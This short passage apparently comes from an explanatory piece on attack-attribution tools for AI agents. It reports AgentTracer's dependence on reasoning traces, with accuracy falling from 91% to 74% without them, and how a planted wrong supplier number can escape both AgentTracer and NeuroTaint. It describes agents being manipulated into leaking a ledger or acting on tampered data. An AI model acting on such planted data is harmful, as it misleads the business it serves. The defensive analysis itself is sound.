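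AgentTracer needs a record of the agent's reasoning, which some commercial models don't reveal. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls in time order instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another set of 100 attacks.

A wrong supplier number is harder to trace than a stolen ledger. The user's request requires the query for S-1024, so AgentTracer would have no basis for marking it. NeuroTaint could link the query to the invoice if the company listed the ledger tool as a sink, but it would find the same link if the invoice contained S-1042, so the link would not show which number is correct.
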